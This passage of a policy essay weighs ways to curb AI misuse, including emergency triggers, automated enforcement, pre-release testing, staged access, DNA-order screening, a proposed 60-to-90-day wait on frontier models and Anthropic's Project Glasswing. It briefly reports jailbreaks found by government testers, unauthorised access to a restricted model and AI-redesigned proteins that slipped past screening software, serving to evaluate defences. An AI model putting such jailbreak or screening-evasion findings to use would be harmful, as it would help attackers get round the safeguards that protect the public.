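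American stock exchanges leave much less to judgement. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The exchanges adopted the first version of these rules after the crash of October 1987. They halted trading four times in March 2020, once within about five minutes of opening. Even a short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, an automatic safeguard in Chicago stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

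A badly chosen trigger can make a crisis worse. On 4 January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it closed after less than half an hour. Investors had apparently rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

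Supervisors were slow to act on problems at Silicon Valley Bank, but the government responded quickly when it failed. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in charge. By Sunday evening the government had guaranteed every deposit, and customers could use their money on Monday. Officials could move this fast because the law already specified who had to approve such a guarantee, and the FDIC had a fund to draw on and staff who had closed hundreds of banks.

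But the Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The bank also did not test in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency facility, and it was not ready to borrow when it suddenly needed cash.

### Emergency plans for AI

The FAA's experience suggests that an AI emergency plan needs a trigger as well as a legal power. The rare events suggested earlier for starting a reporting deadline, such as the copying of a model's weights, would also make good triggers. The plan should specify a first step for each. If someone has copied weights, for example, the developer might cut outgoing traffic at once and call CISA within the hour. Companies should first test their triggers on past records, because people would soon stop trusting one that went off during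 normal use.

The United States has only parts of such a plan. Dedicated shutdown powers are still mostly in bills and proposals. Kornbluh describes the government's testing of AI models as voluntary and not rigorous enough. CISA held its first tabletop exercise on AI incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry, and published a voluntary guide to sharing information the following January. Tabletop exercises can show whether people know whom to call, but not how long it takes to shut down the servers. The White House has also taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, and Amodei (2026) welcomes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could save hours if an attacker were using a model hosted by a Chinese company.

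Planning mostly shortens the time it takes to decide on a response and carry it out. Suppose a developer takes 14 days to flag a biological project and ten more to investigate it, and officials then need a day and a half to order and carry out a shutdown, as they did in June. A perfect plan might cut the last step to an hour, but that would shorten the total response time by only 6%. If the developer instead spots a cyberattack within ten minutes, the same day and a half is nearly all of the response time. Emergency plans are therefore most valuable against fast attacks, but better monitoring would help more against slow ones.

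### Letting software act first

The fastest plan is to automate the decision to intervene. Filters already block individual requests without human approval, and a developer could also let them suspend accounts, cut network connections or withdraw a whole model. If an intruder needs an hour or two to break in, an automated response may be the only one fast enough to stop them.

Automatic decisions can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse people of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update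 after 78 minutes, but many of the machines needed repair by hand.

AI enforcement would face the same problem on a larger scale. In the example of a billion users, a company that suspended everyone the first filter flagged would lock out about 10,000 innocent people for each plotter. An attacker who knew which requests would shut down a model could also send them from stolen accounts and disable the AI tools a water company uses to watch for intruders.

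Software should act without human approval only when the step is narrow, brief and easy to undo. It could slow a suspicious account for an hour while a second model reviews the account's history. The restriction would lapse unless a person renewed it. Software could also cut outgoing traffic from the machines that store model weights, because few people outside the company would notice a mistake. People should still decide whether to withdraw a model that hospitals use.

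### Testing before release

A preventive check that must be completed before a company releases a product delays attackers along with honest customers, whereas any delay in reacting to misuse helps the attacker. Such checks also work against plots that nobody has noticed. At a 2024 conference reported by the Hoover Institution (2024), the historian Philip Zelikow recalled that American intelligence took nearly twenty years to prove that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty against biological weapons.

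Before releasing a model, developers can have testers check whether it can help with an attack and try to bypass its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that in every system it had tested, it had found jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests. But to find one for biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Testing gave developers weaknesses to fix, and attackers would have needed more skill or patience to jailbreak the later model. Testing does not find every weakness, though. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak within days of Fable 5's release.

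In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate to make independent testing mandatory. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* suggests letting a regulator test a model and withhold it from the market if the risk is too great, and compares this to stress tests for banks. The regulator would step in only when the developer wanted to make the model widely available, so research could continue until then.

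Companies also use some models only internally, and these can be more dangerous than anything they sell. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Even if a company never releases such a model, someone could steal it or an employee could misuse it. Amodei would let the government use a well-defined procedure to block training and internal use as well as releases. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this but expects disputes over individual decisions, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well.

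### Staged access and customer checks

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a small group it has vetted and later to others. If the first group finds a problem, the developer has far fewer users to cut off. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October 2026 Anthropic combined Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders early access, with another access programme and divided the combined programme into three tiers.

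Vetting can fail at any of the organisations involved. Just Security notes that unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic announcing it. If each of 50 partners independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. Staged access is therefore better at delaying misuse than at preventing it permanently, and it works best if the developer watches the early accounts closely.

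Checking customers' identities is a weaker form of the same idea. Kornbluh suggests requiring AI companies to know their customers, as banks must. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked some business users for government identity documents before giving them access to certain models. Such checks make it harder for someone to return after a ban, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did within days. They do little against stolen access keys, and a reseller who passes the check may have customers who would not. Honest users also lose some privacy, so identity checks make more sense for a few dangerous abilities than for every chatbot account.

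### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus without a natural sample usually has to buy DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is before shipping.

The evidence on how well this screening works is mixed. In a study published in 2024, Rey Edison and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested it, with the FBI's knowledge, by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The researchers did not assemble a virus, which would have taken considerable skill, but the result suggests that a determined buyer could get past most companies' checks.

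AI has created another way around screening software. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that it had used AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, producing tens of thousands of variants with altered sequences. The software missed many of them. Its makers then improved it, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The team tested the variants only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. But it found the weakness and got most of it fixed before anyone was known to have exploited it.

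A buyer can evade screening by finding one careless seller. The 2024 US rules covered only buyers with federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A buyer can also split an order among several companies so that none sees enough to become suspicious. A legal duty to screen every order, along with a confidential way for sellers to compare suspicious ones, would close much of this gap. These two steps would cost less than most other available measures and would hardly affect ordinary users of AI.

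### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 also proposes slowing the arrival of new abilities. Companies increasingly use AI models to develop better ones, and he wants to limit how fast this happens. Under the proposal, as Lifland quotes it, companies could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

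The table compares the proposal, and a 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, with how long similar work has taken before.

| Task | Time taken or usually allowed | Fits in 14 days? | Fits in 60 to 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of one model by METR | At least one to two weeks | Barely | Yes |
| Investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign, after detection | 10 days | Yes | Yes |
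| New safeguard for Fable 5 and the end of the shutdown | 18 days | No | Yes |
| OpenAI tracing the Hugging Face intrusion to its models, from the first hidden messages | 69 days | No | Only in the longer version |
| Usual deadline that researchers give software makers to repair a flaw | 90 days | No | Barely |
| Agency rule under Senator Kelly's framework | Six months | No | No |
| The EU's 2026 amendments | About seven months | No | No |

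Two or three months would therefore be long enough to test a model, investigate a warning and repair a safeguard, but not to change the law. However, the wait does not cover public release, so a company could sell a new model from the first day, and attackers could use it before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it to develop a successor. To protect against misuse directly, lawmakers would have to apply a similar wait to public release.

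The proposal could still help indirectly by delaying the next, more dangerous model. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

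Even this delay might not give defenders four more months. Slowing American companies would not directly slow Chinese developers of open-weight models. If those developers kept up their pace, a dangerous ability would reach everyone at about the same time, and the lag between closed and open models would shrink. The delay would help more if open-weight developers depended heavily on copying American models, since they would then have to wait too.

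### Too short, or too convenient?

Many critics want a much longer wait. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei earlier wrote of the benefits of gaining "an extra year or two", which the current proposal would not achieve. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the voluntary 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland is more positive about the 14 days as practice, but would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

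Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei calls that delay very substantial because American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

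Enforcement would be difficult too. A company could release many small improvements, none of them "significantly" better than the last, and never have to wait. Lifland generously assumes in the estimate that the wait applies to every improvement. Outsiders would also struggle to tell what a company's researchers were using, which is one reason the proposal depends on independent evaluators working inside the company.

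David Sacks has a different complaint about Amodei's plan. VandeHei and Allen report that he calls it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies can afford the rules and start-ups cannot. He argues that a company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that they make no sense for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September he said that AI companies could slow down on their own and that liability should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

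Sacks has a point about testing. A $5 million evaluation would take 0.025% of annual revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but half at a start-up that earns $10 million. His point is much weaker for the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models, and start-ups rarely train those. Exempting small companies would remove most of the remaining burden, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

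Amodei's other positions don't fit the charge of regulatory capture very well. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that complying with the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. But Anthropic does have a financial interest in the outcome. It went public less than two weeks before the essay appeared, and a rule that slowed all its rivals could protect its lead. This interest is a reason to have an independent agency set the details, but it does not make the proposal wrong. Liability alone, which Sacks prefers, has the weaknesses that Shavell identified.

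### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, makes targets harder to damage by giving defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. It began with about 50 partners, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026), and Just Security reports that Anthropic committed $100 million to it. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the people who maintain it, who are often volunteers.

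Finding flaws has proved much faster than repairing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of findings. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

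A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives a better figure of 629 patched flaws for the same date. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard gave 421 and the list gave 202. In its own programme for open-source software, the security company Trail of Bits also tracks proposed fixes until the maintainers accept them. The table includes an earlier version of Anthropic's dashboard, quoted in a message archived by Openwall (2026).

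| Count | Flaws reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dashboard, 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic's dashboard, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's list, 2 November 2026 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
| Trail of Bits, 2026 | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |

Even by Anthropic's own figures, maintainers averaged only about three fixes a day between the two dates, while Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

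These figures probably understate what Glasswing has achieved. Cornelißen (*Glasswing*, 2026) finds VulnCheck's criticism only partly justified and notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without those fixes appearing in the public count. Some reported flaws may also not be urgent. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a sample as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. According to VulnCheck, maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

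Human labour is the main constraint on both checking flaws and fixing them. Anthropic had collected 37,966 possible flaws by November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic now offers free scans to projects that ask for them (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to maintainers. Paying people to write and test repairs would probably protect more users than finding another 10,000 flaws. Trail of Bits' higher share of fixes is consistent with this, although it works with far fewer projects and may have chosen ones that respond quickly.

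### Resilience and what it cannot absorb

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should generally build resilience instead of restricting access to AI. A model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a request is malicious. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may want it for marketing or for phishing, and an email provider that sees thousands of identical messages is better placed to tell which. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend putting defences where attacks would happen, such as in email filters and software updates.

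Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions make society more fragile. If safety depends on keeping a capability in the hands of a few companies, those companies gain a great deal of power, and a single leak can expose everyone. Stronger defences work whether the attacker uses a stolen model, a downloaded one or none at all. Tools that find software flaws automatically have existed for years, and defenders have benefited by using them on their own code first.

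The argument is persuasive for many cyberattacks. A hospital with tested backups can restore its records, and an electricity company that can run its equipment by hand may keep the power on after an intrusion. Neither has to notice the attacker within minutes. But Glasswing's backlog suggests that repairs can take years, and restrictions may be the only way to gain that time.

Critics of relying on resilience reply that some harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone, and that a new disease could spread faster than medicine can respond. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat, less than a third of the time the first Covid-19 vaccines took. If 100 people were infected at the start and the number of cases doubled every week, there would be about two million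 cases by day 100, before most people had received a dose.

Better ventilation, stockpiled masks and regular testing of sewage for unfamiliar viruses can help against a disease before anyone has identified the pathogen. Governments should pay for these defences whether or not AI makes an attack more likely, because natural pandemics are also a threat. They would slow an outbreak but probably not prevent the first deaths, which alone could amount to a catastrophe. This justifies restricting AI from giving detailed help with making pathogens more dangerous, even if most other uses of AI stay open.
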